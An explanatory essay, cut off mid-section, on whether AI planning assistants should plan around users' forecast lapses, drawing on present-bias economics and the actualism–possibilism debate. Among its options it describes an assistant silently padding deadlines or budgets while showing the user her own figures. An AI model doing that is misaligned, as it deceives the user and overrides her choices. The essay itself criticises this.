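# Should AI Planning Assistants Plan Around a User's Predicted Lapses?

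## What planning around predicted lapses means

A planning assistant is software, now usually running on a language model, that makes or maintains a person's schedule, budget or list of commitments. The user tells it what they intend to do, such as finish a report by Friday or keep restaurant spending under a certain sum. If the software also has a record of what the user did in the past, it can estimate how far the user will fall short this time. This estimate is a slippage forecast, and designers must decide whether the assistant should plan around the intention or the forecast. Economists have studied much the same choice in people who plan for themselves, and philosophers have debated whether someone who expects to fail at the best course of action should attempt it anyway.

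Maya, a hypothetical user, writes reports for clients. On Monday she tells her assistant that she will finish a report by Friday. She delivered four of her last ten reports on time. She also budgets £150 a month for eating out but usually spends £250. She could work out both figures herself but probably never has. The assistant could respond in several ways.

| Response | The report | The restaurant budget |
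|---|---|---|
| Plan for the stated intention | Friday goes into the calendar and to the client | £150 goes into the budget |
| Plan for it, with support | Friday stands; the assistant blocks out Wednesday, mutes notifications and prepares an outline | £150 stands; the assistant sends a warning when spending reaches £100 |
| Add slack and disclose it | Maya sees a Friday target, a Tuesday promise to the client and the reason for the gap | Maya sees a £150 target, a £100 reserve and the reason for it |
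| Add slack silently | The client gets Tuesday; Maya sees only Friday | The assistant trims her projected savings by £100; Maya sees only the £150 |
| Advise against the commitment | The assistant recommends that she turn the job down | The assistant recommends that she drop the target, or the holiday that depends on it |

A *holding plan* is based on Maya's stated intention and keeps to Friday, with or without support. An *accommodating plan* is based on the forecast and adds slack, which can be time, money or a number of permitted misses. An assistant makes a *silent adjustment* when it changes the plan because of the forecast without telling Maya. People did this long before software did. For example, a secretary might write 1.45 in the diary for a two o'clock meeting because the boss is always late. That adjustment moves the time earlier, so accommodation need not look lenient. An assistant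 can also use the forecast to judge whether Maya should make the commitment at all, as when it advises her to turn the job down.

Each of these does some harm when it goes wrong. If Maya's past rate holds, a client who is told "Friday" will get the work late six times out of ten. If the client is told "Tuesday" instead, Maya may lose the job to someone who offered Friday, possibly in a week when she would have finished on time. In the budget, the difference between planning on £150 and £250 a month is £1,200 a year. If she plans on the lower figure and spends the higher one, she has to take that money from something else when the bills arrive. Planning on £250 means giving up in advance £1,200 that she meant to keep.

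### Lapses, obstacles and bad estimates

A lapse is a failure to do what one intended and was able to do. Maya lapsed if she had the client's figures, had a fair idea of how many hours the report needed, still meant to write it on Wednesday, and spent the day tidying her files. The report could also be late for reasons that don't count as a lapse. If the client didn't send the figures until Friday morning, circumstances prevented her from finishing. If she set aside eight hours and worked all of them, but the report needed fourteen, she misjudged the job, a common error that psychologists call the planning fallacy. If she decided on Wednesday, for good reasons, that another client's work mattered more, she changed her mind.

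The distinction matters because each cause of lateness needs a different remedy. If a fourteen-hour job has been given eight hours, a reminder to start won't help. The assistant should schedule fourteen hours, and few users would take offence. If the client's figures are late, the remedy is an email to the client. A reminder may well help with a lapse, whereas extra time could make the lapse more likely. But a log of ten delivery dates shows that six reports were late, not why. Timestamps on the client's files and Maya's drafts would distinguish some of these cases, but an assistant with only the log could forecast lateness quite accurately and still choose the wrong remedy.

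### Present bias

Some lapses are plain forgetting. The harder ones happen to people who remember perfectly well what they meant to do, and the usual economic account of these is *present bias*, extra weight on costs and rewards that are immediate. In the simplest model a person values a course of action, at the moment of choosing, as

U = u₀ + β(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …), with 0 < β < 1.

Here u₀ is the value of what the action brings now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the values of what it brings in later periods, with drawbacks counted as negative. Fuller versions also discount each further period of delay a little, which hardly matters over a week. The factor β shrinks everything later by the same proportion, whether it comes tomorrow or next month. Two future events therefore keep their relative weights until one of them becomes the present and gains weight relative to the other.

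Let β be ½. Writing on Wednesday costs Maya 6 units of effort, and delivering on Friday is worth 10.

- On Monday: ½ × (−6) + ½ × 10 = +2, so Maya plans to write on Wednesday.
- On Wednesday: −6 + ½ × 10 = −1, so Maya puts it off.

Maya changed her mind between Monday and Wednesday without learning anything new. This kind of reversal happens whenever βB < C < B, where B is the benefit and C is the cost, which here means any cost between 5 and 10. Below 5 she does the work when the day comes, and above 10 she would never have planned it. An assistant can therefore help by bringing the cost below 5. If its outline lowers Wednesday's cost to 4.5, the sum becomes −4.5 + 5 = +0.5 and she writes. With eating out, the timing is reversed, since the pleasure comes tonight and the cost at the end of the month. Calling these reversals a "bias" assumes that Maya is right on Monday about what her Wednesday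 is worth, which the arithmetic alone does not establish.

Maya's beliefs about herself matter as much as β. A *naive* person does not foresee their own present bias. If Maya is naive, she assumes on Monday that she will see things the same way on Wednesday, so she promises the report for Friday in good faith, and she may do so again after six late reports. A *sophisticated* person foresees the bias and plans for it. She might arrange to show a colleague a draft on Wednesday evening, or promise the report for Tuesday in the first place. Economists express the difference as a second number, the β that a person expects to have in future. This is 1 for a naive person and the true β for a sophisticated one, and most people presumably fall somewhere between. Foresight does not always help, since in some multi-period cases of the same model the sophisticated person gives in sooner than the naive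 one.

An assistant that forecasts a user's slippage gives the user something like sophistication from outside. If Maya is sophisticated, the Friday deadline she states may already include slack, and an assistant that adds more would then count the same lapse twice. If she is naive, she doesn't expect to slip and will probably think the forecast is wrong.

### What assistants of late 2026 can see and do

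Consumer assistants now on sale can access most of the data needed to forecast a user's lapses. On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for adults in the United States. According to Meta's description, quoted in ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), Muse takes a goal the user shares, helps to develop a plan, coordinates the user's time and resources, and "then advances the work on its own". One suggested use is a year-long exercise plan, during which a user will probably miss many planned sessions. Muse can also control a user's email, calendar and health information on command, as Albergotti reported in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (2026).

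OpenAI followed later in September with Dots, agents in ChatGPT, and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts. In another, it notices that a television the user bought weeks ago has dropped in price, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots*, found that his new agent began with very little access and requested each further permission when a task required it.

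The closest match for Maya's restaurant budget is a separate ChatGPT feature. According to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, once a user connects a bank account, the feature tracks spending by category, compares this month with recent trends, helps plan budgets, and stores "financial memories" such as a savings goal. The user's goal and spending are then in one place. The feature cannot move money or pay bills, so it could show someone like Maya the £250 but could not keep her to £150. It is also available only to users in the United States, so Maya, who budgets in pounds, would have to type in her own figures.

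Planning around lapses also requires memory. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that builds a picture of the user from many past conversations and updates it over time, with a summary that the user can read and correct. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip ends. That update is usually right because most planned trips happen. Applied to Maya's Friday report, the same method would wrongly record the report as sent in six cases out of ten, so software that keeps a record of lapses would also need to check her sent mail.

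A small research prototype already plans around predicted behaviour in the open. Kadaboina (2026), in *Jagarin*, built an Android app that turns companies' emails into dated duties, such as an insurance renewal or a prescription refill, and decides when to remind the user. Each time the phone wakes the app, it computes a score from four signals:

- how near the date is to the best window for that duty (weight 0.35)
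- the predicted chance that the user will respond to a notification now (0.25)
- how fast waiting destroys value (0.25)
- whether another duty could share the session (0.15)

In Kadaboina's design, the forecast can change when prompts arrive but in effect cannot cancel the duty. The app sends a nudge when the forecast score exceeds a threshold, initially 0.30. The threshold falls by 0.05 each time the user answers a nudge and rises by 0.05 each time they ignore one. Someone who keeps ignoring nudges therefore gets fewer of them, and two people with the same duty may get reminders on different days. Within a set period before the deadline, the app sends a reminder regardless of the forecast.

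Kadaboina's statistical model predicted with modest accuracy which notifications users would answer. On 3.4 million notifications from 342 people, it ranked an answered notification above an ignored one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of the notifications came from social and messaging apps, and answering one is very different from renewing insurance.

An assistant also needs to draw the right lesson from a long record. *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on simulated year-long calendars for ten invented professionals. For each calendar, the models chose 104 times which of five clashing events to accept. GPT-5, a model from 2025, chose wrongly 35% of the time over the year, compared with 80% for random guessing. Its error rate fell by only about 9% between the first quarter of the year and the last, despite feedback after every choice. This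 is weak evidence about what Maya's assistant could infer today, because Dots run on much newer models and the test concerned which meetings people prefer rather than which intentions they abandon.

How far the assistant should act on an inference is a separate question. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an agent keep observed facts, such as an explicit instruction, apart from states it has only inferred. It also distinguishes between preparing an action, suggesting it and carrying it out. With the same forecast, Maya's assistant could draft a note to the client proposing Tuesday and then keep it in reserve, show it to Maya, or send it.

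### Three worries

Slack may feed the procrastination it is meant to absorb. *Enabling* means making a lapse easier, or its consequences smaller, in a way that increases lapses. The earlier numbers show how this could happen. With the assistant's outline, the effort of writing on Wednesday is 4.5 and finishing by Friday is worth 10, so Maya's sum on Wednesday is −4.5 + ½ × 10 = 0.5, and she writes. Now suppose she learns that the client expects nothing until Tuesday, so finishing by Friday is worth only 8. The sum becomes −4.5 + ½ × 8 = −0.5, and she puts the work off despite the outline, although on Monday she still sincerely meant to do it. Real people may not respond this way, and the case against accommodating plans depends a good deal on how many do.

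An assistant could avoid that effect by hiding the slack, since Maya would still believe the deadline was Friday, but this raises the worry about quietly lowered expectations. Suppose the assistant budgets £250 for eating out while showing Maya a target of £150. The bills clear, no warning appears, and nothing prompts her to notice that her target no longer affects the plan. If her spending drifts up to £280, the forecast rises too. After a year, she has a different budget from the one she chose, though she never decided that eating out mattered more to her than saving.

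The worry about respect would remain even if accommodating plans worked perfectly. Maya may think of herself as someone who meets deadlines, or who is becoming such a person, and she offers "Friday" as a commitment. An assistant that converts it into a 40% chance treats her commitment as a mere forecast. A friend who answered "so, Tuesday then" might be right and still insult her. But a friend who accepted "Friday" after she had missed six such deadlines might only be humouring her, and it is not obvious which friend takes her more seriously. There is some evidence that people care about more than results. In a scenario-based study with 30 participants, Oh and colleagues found that trust fell sharply after an agent showed more or less initiative than the person wanted just once, even when the outcome was correct, and that a return to good behaviour did not necessarily restore it. However,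 those participants were reacting to how much initiative the agent took, not to its low opinion of their reliability.

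## The case for planning around the forecast

People who favour an accommodating plan usually start with the client, who needs to know when the report will arrive. However sincere Maya is on Monday, an assistant that tells the client "Friday" is giving a date that will probably be wrong. Supporters don't think recognising this requires a low opinion of Maya. She would want the assistant to allow for a train that usually runs late, and they see no reason to treat her own habits differently when those are the most likely cause of delay.

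Philosophers call the underlying view *actualism*. It holds that what you ought to do now depends on what you would do later. The rival view, *possibilism*, holds that what you ought to do now depends on the best course you could follow, whether or not you would. The dispute grew out of a technical argument in the late 1960s about whether utilitarianism contradicts itself, but philosophers have mostly debated it using one example.

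### Professor Procrastinate

Holly Goldman, who later published as Holly Smith, introduced the example in 1978, and Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, built their defence of actualism around a version of it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper that the student will soon give as a job talk. There are three possible outcomes, from best to worst:

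1. Procrastinate agrees and reviews the paper. The student gets a first-rate job offer.
2. Procrastinate declines. The student asks someone else, gets mediocre comments and receives a second-rate offer.
3. Procrastinate agrees and never reviews the paper. The student gets no offer.

Procrastinate can do the review, but if she agreed, she would freely put it off until it was too late. Should she agree?

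Actualists say she should decline. They value each option by what would happen if she took it, including what she herself would do later. The student would end up with no job if she agreed and a second-rate one if she declined, so declining is better. Possibilists say she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she can do.

Both sides accept that Procrastinate can write the review and that she won't. They disagree about whether "agree and then write" should count as an option for her today. Goldman changed her mind on this point. She first counted a later act as within a person's ability if each step towards it would be open to them when its time came, which makes the review something Procrastinate can do. She later added the requirement that the person would do the later act if they wanted now to do it. Procrastinate fails that test because nothing she wants or intends today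 will get the review written. Goldman made the change because a person cannot use an instruction to follow a course that none of their present intentions would bring about.

Actualists argue against possibilism mainly by raising the stakes. In *What's wrong with possibilism*, Woodard (2009) imagines that Smith must accept or decline an invitation to help at a charity event next weekend. Smith could help but wouldn't, and his failure to turn up after accepting would destroy the charity and cause enormous harm. A possibilist still has to say that he ought to accept. It is hard to believe that this harm has no bearing on whether he should.

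Possibilists have an answer, which Woodard calls a good one. They can say that the disaster matters a great deal to whether Smith has done something wrong, since he ought to have accepted and helped, but that it doesn't affect whether he ought to accept.

### Buying a ticket for a flight you won't board

Woodard responds by changing the example so that only Smith's own interests are at stake. It would be best for Smith to buy a plane ticket and later board the plane. He could board, but he wouldn't. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, called Plane Tickets, he is a little afraid of flying. The worst outcome is that he buys the ticket and stays at home, and the second best is that he keeps his money. It seems almost perverse to say that Smith should buy the ticket because he is able to board. Woodard argues that if Smith's future conduct matters to what is prudent, it should also matter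 to what is morally required, unless someone can explain why the two differ.

Planning assistants deal with tickets, gym memberships, evening classes and holidays far more often than with job talks, and in these cases a bad plan usually harms the person who made it. Suppose Maya wants to put down a deposit on a £1,200 holiday that she can afford only if she keeps to her restaurant budget. If she spends as much as usual, she won't be able to pay the balance and will lose the deposit. Few friends would urge her to book just because she could cook at home. Baker (2012) gives a similar example in *Knowing Yourself—and Giving Up on Your Own Agency in the Process*, in which someone who often overeats shouldn't keep junk food in the house, even if his friends would visit more often for it and he could leave it alone.

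The Stanford Encyclopedia describes intuitions about such cases as "at least mixed" among theorists of rational choice. The possibilist Michael Zimmerman holds that what matters in both prudence and morality is what a person can control, and boarding the plane is within Smith's control. His view is consistent, but it implies that Smith ought to buy a ticket that will go to waste.

Woodard also compares the case with choices that depend on somebody else. Suppose that Jones, rather than Smith, would have to take the second step, and everyone knows that Jones won't. Possibilists agree that Smith should then take the prediction into account. They make an exception only for a person's own future acts, which Woodard finds "gratuitously extreme". Ordinary reasons for acting concern what the act would bring about. Possibilists need a more unusual kind of reason, by which an act can be worth doing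 because it belongs to the best available pattern of acts, even if the rest of the pattern will never happen. Woodard allows that such reasons may exist, but he doesn't see why they would cancel the ordinary ones. He recommends that people with possibilist sympathies look for a more moderate view that gives weight to both.

The comparison applies to assistants because possibilists let predictions about other agents count, and to the assistant, Maya is another agent. The assistant can therefore consider whether she is likely to write on Wednesday. A possibilist could hold that Maya ought to promise Friday and that her assistant ought to prepare for Tuesday. This distinction is less clear when the assistant acts in her name, since an email offering Tuesday is, as far as the client can tell, Maya's own offer.

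### How likely is likely enough

Procrastinate's failure is certain by stipulation. Maya's is only probable, and most forecasts are like hers. The natural extension of actualism is to weigh each outcome by its chance. Let *a* be the value of committing and following through, *b* the value of declining, and *c* the value of committing and failing, with *a* the highest and *c* the lowest. If *p* is the chance of following through, committing is worth *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c* on average. That is at least as good as declining when

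p ≥ (b − c) / (a − c).

Suppose that, for Maya, promising Friday and delivering is worth 10, offering Tuesday is worth 6, and promising Friday and missing it is worth 0. Promising Friday is then the better choice only if her chance of delivering by Friday is above (6 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.6. Her record suggests a chance of 0.4, so promising Friday is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, and she should offer Tuesday, which is worth 6.

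*Probabilism* (2023) defends a version of this rule with a medical example. Stella can give a patient, Bob, two injections that together would cure him, which is worth 10. In one version, the first injection alone would kill him (−10,000), while giving neither would leave him ill but no worse (0). If there is a 10% chance that Stella would go on to give the second injection, starting is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10,000) = −8,999, so she shouldn't start. In another version, Bob's illness will kill him tomorrow if untreated, so doing nothing is worth −9,999 and she should start, even though her chance of finishing is still 10%. A strict actualist who knew that she would stop halfway would tell her not to start in either version, and a possibilist would tell her to start in both.

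Depending on the stakes, it can also be a mistake to count on someone who is quite reliable. In *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, Cohen and Timmerman describe Alice, who is invited to her ex-partner's wedding. Going and staying sober is worth 20, declining and working on a paper is worth 15, and going and getting drunk is worth −20. In their story, Alice would certainly drink if she went. But with those values, accepting would make sense only if she were at least 87.5% likely to stay sober, because going sober is worth only 5 more than working on the paper.

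| Case | Follow through (*a*) | Decline (*b*) | Commit and fail (*c*) | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's report | 10 | 6 | 0 | 60% |
| Maya, with a client who doesn't much mind lateness | 10 | 6 | 4 | 33% |
| Maya, with a client who would leave over it | 10 | 6 | −10 | 80% |
| Alice's wedding invitation | 20 | 15 | −20 | 87.5% |
| Stella, when stopping halfway kills a patient who would have lived | 10 | 0 | −10,000 | 99.9% |
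| Stella, when the patient will otherwise die tomorrow | 10 | −9,999 | −10,000 | 0.01% |

Maya's record is the same in all three of her rows, but with the easygoing client she should promise Friday. A log of delivery dates supplies at most *p*. An assistant that turns every 40% forecast into a later date assumes the other three numbers without asking her, and she may well know things about this client that it doesn't.

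*Probabilism* ties the rule to a theory of free will on which there is no fact in advance about what Stella would freely do, only an objective chance. Designers needn't accept that theory to use the rule, because the calculation works equally well with a probability estimated from past behaviour, although the answer is then only as good as the estimate.

The more serious difficulty is that *p* has to be the chance that Maya follows through *given the plan under consideration*, but her record comes from ten reports she wrote under whatever arrangements she had at the time. Suppose an outline and a clear Wednesday would raise her chance of delivering by Friday to 0.7. Promising Friday with that support is then worth 7, more than promising Tuesday. An actualist should recommend it, because actualism concerns what would happen under each option, and support changes that.

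The same point can count against the accommodating plan. Tuesday's value of 6 might come from an 80% chance that Maya meets the later date, which is worth 7.5 if she does and nothing if she doesn't. If learning about the extra days led her to start later and cut that chance to 50%, offering Tuesday would be worth only 3.75, slightly less than promising Friday with no help. Whether the extra days would have that effect is an empirical question, so a designer applying actualism needs to know how Maya behaves when she has a Tuesday deadline, as well as how often she has missed Fridays.

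### What Maya should do and what the assistant should tell her

Goldman also raised an objection to possibilism about advice. Suppose Procrastinate asks a friend whether to agree to review the student's paper, and the friend knows that she would almost certainly never do it. It seems obvious that he should tell her to decline. If that is the right advice, presumably she ought to decline, contrary to what possibilists claim.

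Fred Feldman and Erik Carlson accept the point about advice but reject the inference. The friend, like everyone else, ought to do the best he can. Procrastinate won't review the paper whatever he says, so the best he can do is get her to decline, and he should say whatever achieves that. It doesn't follow that *she* ought to decline. Feldman, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, accepts the awkward consequence that sometimes, "to advise in the best possible way, we must give false advice". He imagines a contrary child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right.

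This is a reasonable defence of possibilism, but it gives the designer of an assistant most of what they would want from actualism, because both camps now agree that the friend should say "decline". An assistant mostly gives advice, and on this view what it should tell Maya can differ from what she ought to do. Perhaps she ought to promise Friday and write on Wednesday, but the assistant may still do best to recommend Tuesday.

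The defence works only if nothing the friend says will get the review written. The friend can only talk, whereas an assistant can also help with the work. If that help would get Maya's report finished by Friday, Feldman's reasoning no longer favours Tuesday. If the assistant still planned for Tuesday, it too would be doing less than the best it could.

In Maya's case, the assistant probably doesn't need to say anything false either. Some possibilists distinguish between unconditional and conditional obligations. On their view, Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to agree and write the review, but given that she won't write it, she ought to decline. An assistant could likewise tell Maya, "If you don't expect to write on Wednesday, offer the client Tuesday." Actualists and possibilists can both accept that sentence, and it lets Maya judge whether she will write on Wednesday. A conditional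 like this wouldn't help with the contrary child, and whether an assistant may ever say something false because it works is a separate question about honesty.

### Does this let people off the hook?

The most common complaint about actualism is that it rewards bad character. Procrastinate escapes a duty to help the student only because she is the sort of person who wouldn't do it, while a colleague with the same skills and better habits has to spend her weekend on the paper. Baker objects that on the actualist view we are "justified in abandoning our obligations because we will abandon our obligations".

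His most forceful example, adapted from an earlier paper, takes place in a power plant. Sarah can prevent an explosion by holding down a lever for a short time, but there is a spider on it. She is afraid of spiders, though her fear wouldn't force her to let go. If she tried to hold the lever down, she would eventually choose to let go and run, and everyone would die. If she sounds the alarm and leaves at once, half the people in the plant will survive. Actualists have to say that she ought to sound the alarm. Baker replies that she can't justify letting half her colleagues die by pointing out that she would otherwise have chosen to let them all die.

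An actualist can answer that Sarah does the right thing but deserves blame for the character that made it right. Baker tests that answer on Bob, who has just lost a tennis match and will punch his opponent if he goes to the net to shake hands. Bob walks off instead. An imagined double with the same temper feels the same rage, but controls himself and shakes hands. The double has behaved better, and only Bob's opponent has any reason to be annoyed. So Bob seems to have done something wrong by walking off, in addition to having a bad temper.

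That is a good argument, but Baker doesn't conclude that the possibilists are right. He thinks it would be "horribly irresponsible" for Bob to approach the net if he knows that he usually gives in to his anger. In Baker's diagnosis, ordinary morality contains three principles that can't all be true:

- If a trait of yours will lead you to do wrong in some situation, you have decisive reason to avoid the situation, provided that avoiding it sacrifices nothing more important.
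- If you have decisive moral reason to do something, you are justified in doing it.
- You can't justify an act that would otherwise be wrong by pointing out that you would freely have done something worse.

Actualists give up the last of these and possibilists give up the first. If Baker is right, anyone who resolves the conflict will say something that sounds absurd about some case, and actualists do so in the Sarah example.

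Actualists can also point out that possibilism sometimes lets people off the hook too. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Apathetic Andy, who could give his spare money to charity tomorrow but will do so only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which he finds tedious. If he plays video games tonight, he will spend the money on more games. Since Andy *could* play tonight and donate tomorrow, possibilists must allow him to play. Actualists require him to read, because reading would lead him to donate. Actualism can therefore be stricter than possibilism about steps that would change how a person later behaves. If promising a colleague a draft on Wednesday would get Maya writing, an actualist will say that she ought to make that promise and that her four-out-of-ten record doesn't excuse her from it.

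How far the complaint applies to planning depends on whether the user already owes anyone anything. On Monday the client has no claim to a Friday report, so Maya wrongs nobody by offering Tuesday. If she has promised Friday, then by Thursday the client does have a claim, and "I was never likely to finish" is a poor reason for moving the date. The objection therefore has little force against an assistant that adds slack before the user makes a commitment, and rather more against one that loosens commitments afterwards. The attitude itself is also a concern. In *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, White (2020) would limit how far people may hedge against themselves, and sees a kind of bad faith in a friend who merely predicts that he himself will gamble away a windfall.

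### Obligations that cannot all be met

The other standard objection is that actualism can imply logically incompatible obligations. If Procrastinate compares agreeing with declining, actualism implies that she ought to decline. If she compares whole courses of action, agreeing and then writing is the best, so the same rule implies that she ought to do that.

Jackson and Pargetter accept both conclusions. They also accept that no ethical theory should make it impossible for someone to do everything they ought to do, and they deny that theirs does. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a blog post by an actualist, quotes their explanation. Procrastinate's only reason to decline is that she wouldn't write the review if she agreed. If she did agree and then write it, that would be false, so she would have no duty to decline and would have done everything she ought to do. But their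 view requires them to reject a principle that most people take for granted, because they say that Procrastinate ought to agree-and-write but deny that she ought to agree.

On their account, the two obligations don't conflict because each is relative to a different set of options, so it matters who chooses the options. Offering Tuesday scores 6, which is better than the 4 for what Maya would otherwise do, promise Friday without support. But if promising Friday with support is also an option, it scores 7, and Tuesday is no longer the best. Critics call a related difficulty the lumping problem, where an option can be judged obligatory only because the comparison lumps all the alternatives into whatever the person would do instead. An assistant that offers a user two buttons, "keep Friday" and "move to Tuesday", creates this problem because "keep Friday" doesn't distinguish between Friday with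 and without support.

Goldman had already proposed a way to avoid the conflict in 1976. On her proposal, a person should consider the acts she can perform right now, choose the one that would turn out best, and only then consider the next step. Procrastinate's only obligation at the outset is therefore to decline. This is simpler, and probably closer to how scheduling software would work, but it gives up the claim that she also ought to agree and write, which Jackson and Pargetter could at least use to say that she isn't entirely excused.

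In any case, the blog post argues, their explanation doesn't work when failure is likely but not certain. If Procrastinate writes the review against overwhelming odds, it is still true that she was overwhelmingly likely not to. Her reason for declining therefore remains, and she has not met both obligations. The post proposes instead that reasons apply only to single acts, not to sequences, because nobody can perform a sequence all at once. On this view, Procrastinate ought to decline. It would be good if she disobeyed and wrote the review, but she has no obligation to do so.

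Not every critic of possibilism would go that far. Douglas Portmore, according to *Portmore on Possibilism* (2009), holds that a moral theory must judge sequences of acts as well as single acts. In his example, a patient needs one of two drugs but would die from taking both, so a doctor may give either drug but not both. Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, is less demanding. Procrastinate can satisfy actualism by declining, or by agreeing and then writing the review. The second is better by the theory's own standards, so a person who declines can follow the theory faithfully and still end up with a worse result than it allows. Fullhart argues that this is no reason to reject a theory, because it can still be consistent and guide action.

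In Maya's version of the case, the forecast is uncertain. If she ignores the assistant, promises Friday and delivers, the client gets the report four days before the Tuesday the assistant suggested, but the advice was still sound given the evidence available on Monday.

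## The case for holding users to their stated intentions

The case for keeping Friday in Maya's plan starts naturally with possibilism, which holds that her poor record has no bearing on what she ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the "best course" as the best series of acts open to a person over the rest of her life, and each act in that series is obligatory because it belongs to the series. So Procrastinate ought to agree to the review, and someone deciding whether to teach a summer course should ask whether she could teach it well, not whether she would.

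Possibilism keeps the principle that Jackson and Pargetter had to reject, so anyone who ought to agree and write also ought to agree. But as Woodard's charity example showed, a person who does only the first half of what possibilism requires can bring about the worst available result.

Possibilists such as Patricia Greenspan and Michael Zimmerman reply by distinguishing conditional from unconditional obligations. If Maya won't write on Wednesday, she has a conditional obligation to offer Tuesday, but this doesn't cancel her unconditional obligation to promise Friday and write. By offering Tuesday she avoids the worst outcome, but she still doesn't do what she ought to have done.

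This answers the objection, but it weakens the case for a holding plan. Both obligations apply at once, but the email to the client can name only one date. Since possibilists let other people act on predictions about Maya, a defender of the holding plan needs a further reason why it is wrong for anyone to respond to a person's stated intention with a forecast.

### Deciding and predicting

The philosopher Berislav Marušić offers such a reason in his 2015 book *Evidence and Agency*, which he explained in an interview with Richard Marshall. He starts with a puzzle about promises like Maya's. Her promise seems insincere if she believes that she may well miss Friday, as her record suggests, but she seems irrational if she believes she will deliver. Either way, she seems likely to mislead the client. Yet people make such promises whenever they marry or give up smoking, and Marušić wants to show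 that they need not be doing anything wrong.

He first rejects some easier solutions, such as promising only to *try*. That makes sense when something might prevent you, such as a late train. But a promise to try to be faithful "rings hollow", because a person can fail to be faithful only by ceasing to try. If Maya's tidying is the only threat to Friday, she presents her own choice as bad luck by saying "I'll try".

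Another solution is to require good evidence of success before anyone makes a promise. Marušić objects that this would rule out difficult commitments even when they are extremely important. He also doesn't think Maya can know she will finish merely because she has decided to, the way someone who decides to have an espresso knows she will have one. Maya's record undermines that knowledge. Similarly, someone who often makes mistakes in long calculations can't claim to know an answer even when her working is correct.

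His own solution has four steps:

1. A person can settle what she will do in two ways. She can predict it from evidence, or she can decide it by weighing the reasons for and against doing it.
2. When the matter is up to her, she can and should decide. If Maya consults her log to find out whether she will write on Wednesday, she treats her own choice as something that will happen to her. Marušić calls this akin to *bad faith*, Jean-Paul Sartre's term for denying one's own freedom.
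3. The reasons for doing something difficult can be excellent even when the evidence of success is poor. She can then rationally decide to do it, and rationally believe that she will.
4. She must still take her past failures into account, but as evidence of how difficult the task is, which bears on whether it is worth doing and how to prepare.

Marušić illustrates the last step with a marathon that allocates its starting places by lottery. You have an 80% chance of getting a place and, if you get one, an 80% chance of running the race. Marušić thinks these two chances call for different attitudes, though a forecaster would simply multiply them to get 64%. You can't decide to win the lottery, so you decide to run *if* you get a place. But a decision to run can't be conditional on running, so you take the second 80% as a sign that running will take resolve and months of training.

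Maya's Friday deadline also depends partly on others and partly on her. She doesn't control when the client's figures arrive, so she can promise the report for Friday on the condition that they come by Tuesday. Writing on Wednesday is up to her, so her assistant should respond to her record by clearing the day and preparing an outline. Marušić's argument therefore favours a holding plan with support, and it applies only to lapses, not to obstacles or underestimated jobs.

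Treating Maya's record as evidence of difficulty also changes the calculation. With a 40% chance of delivering, promising Friday was worth 4 on average and offering Tuesday was worth 6. Now she leaves out the 40% and asks what finishing by Friday would take. Suppose she would have to cancel a lunch and leave her phone in another room, which she counts as a loss of 2. Delivering on Friday is worth 10, which is 4 more than offering Tuesday, so the inconvenience is worth it. It wouldn't be if she counted it as a loss of 5.

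### Forecasts about oneself

That omission is hard to accept. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) argues that people can, and often should, use predictions about themselves when they make decisions. She starts with cases in which the prediction is welcome. For example, your best friend, whose judgement you trust, might be certain that you will adopt a child when you haven't yet decided. Her prediction can't make the decision for you, but you don't have to forget it while you decide. If anything, as you come to see the reasons for adopting, you become surer that she knows you well.

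The prediction is unwelcome in Maya's case because she has reason to do one thing and her record suggests she will do another. Hieronymi regards this as an ordinary kind of weakness of will. Someone who has to plan around her own later choice can't count on herself, and the best remedy is a strategy that makes the better choice likely, such as a side bet on finishing. If no strategy is available, she may have to settle for second best. Hieronymi thinks that Professor Procrastinate, who is a man in her version, should decline, and that it would be irresponsible for him simply to redouble his resolve. She reserves the charge of bad faith for people who pretend that the prediction leaves them no decision to make.

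She also doubts that "difficulty" captures what is wrong. Writing on Wednesday may be Maya's easiest option, but she can't rely on herself to do it. Suppose two freelancers would each lose 2 units by protecting a Wednesday. One nearly always uses such a day well and the other rarely does, yet the difficulty calculation gives the same result for both. Marušić could reply that the second freelancer needs stronger precautions. That is often good advice, but it works only while there are precautions left to add.

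Hieronymi's argument seems to me the stronger one in this exchange, though she admits that she may still owe an answer to Marušić's puzzle about promising. If she is right, an assistant can show Maya that she has met four deadlines in ten without corrupting her decision, but it would corrupt her decision if it presented Friday's deadline as already missed.

### When a prediction wrongs someone

Maya's assistant can't settle what she will do on Wednesday by deciding it, because that is up to her. Marušić accepts that other people can't do this either, and for their case he turns to P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). Strawson distinguished two attitudes we can take to a person. In the *participant* attitude, we argue with her, trust her, and feel gratitude or resentment for how she treats us. In the *objective* attitude, we regard her as something "to be managed or handled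 or cured or trained". Strawson thought we can't truly reason with someone while our attitude to her is wholly objective.

Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, argue that a belief alone can wrong someone in this way. The idea is puzzling because the fact that a belief is insulting is no evidence that it is false. But if a belief wrongs someone only when the evidence doesn't support it, the ordinary rules of evidence already forbid it, and a moral rule would add nothing.

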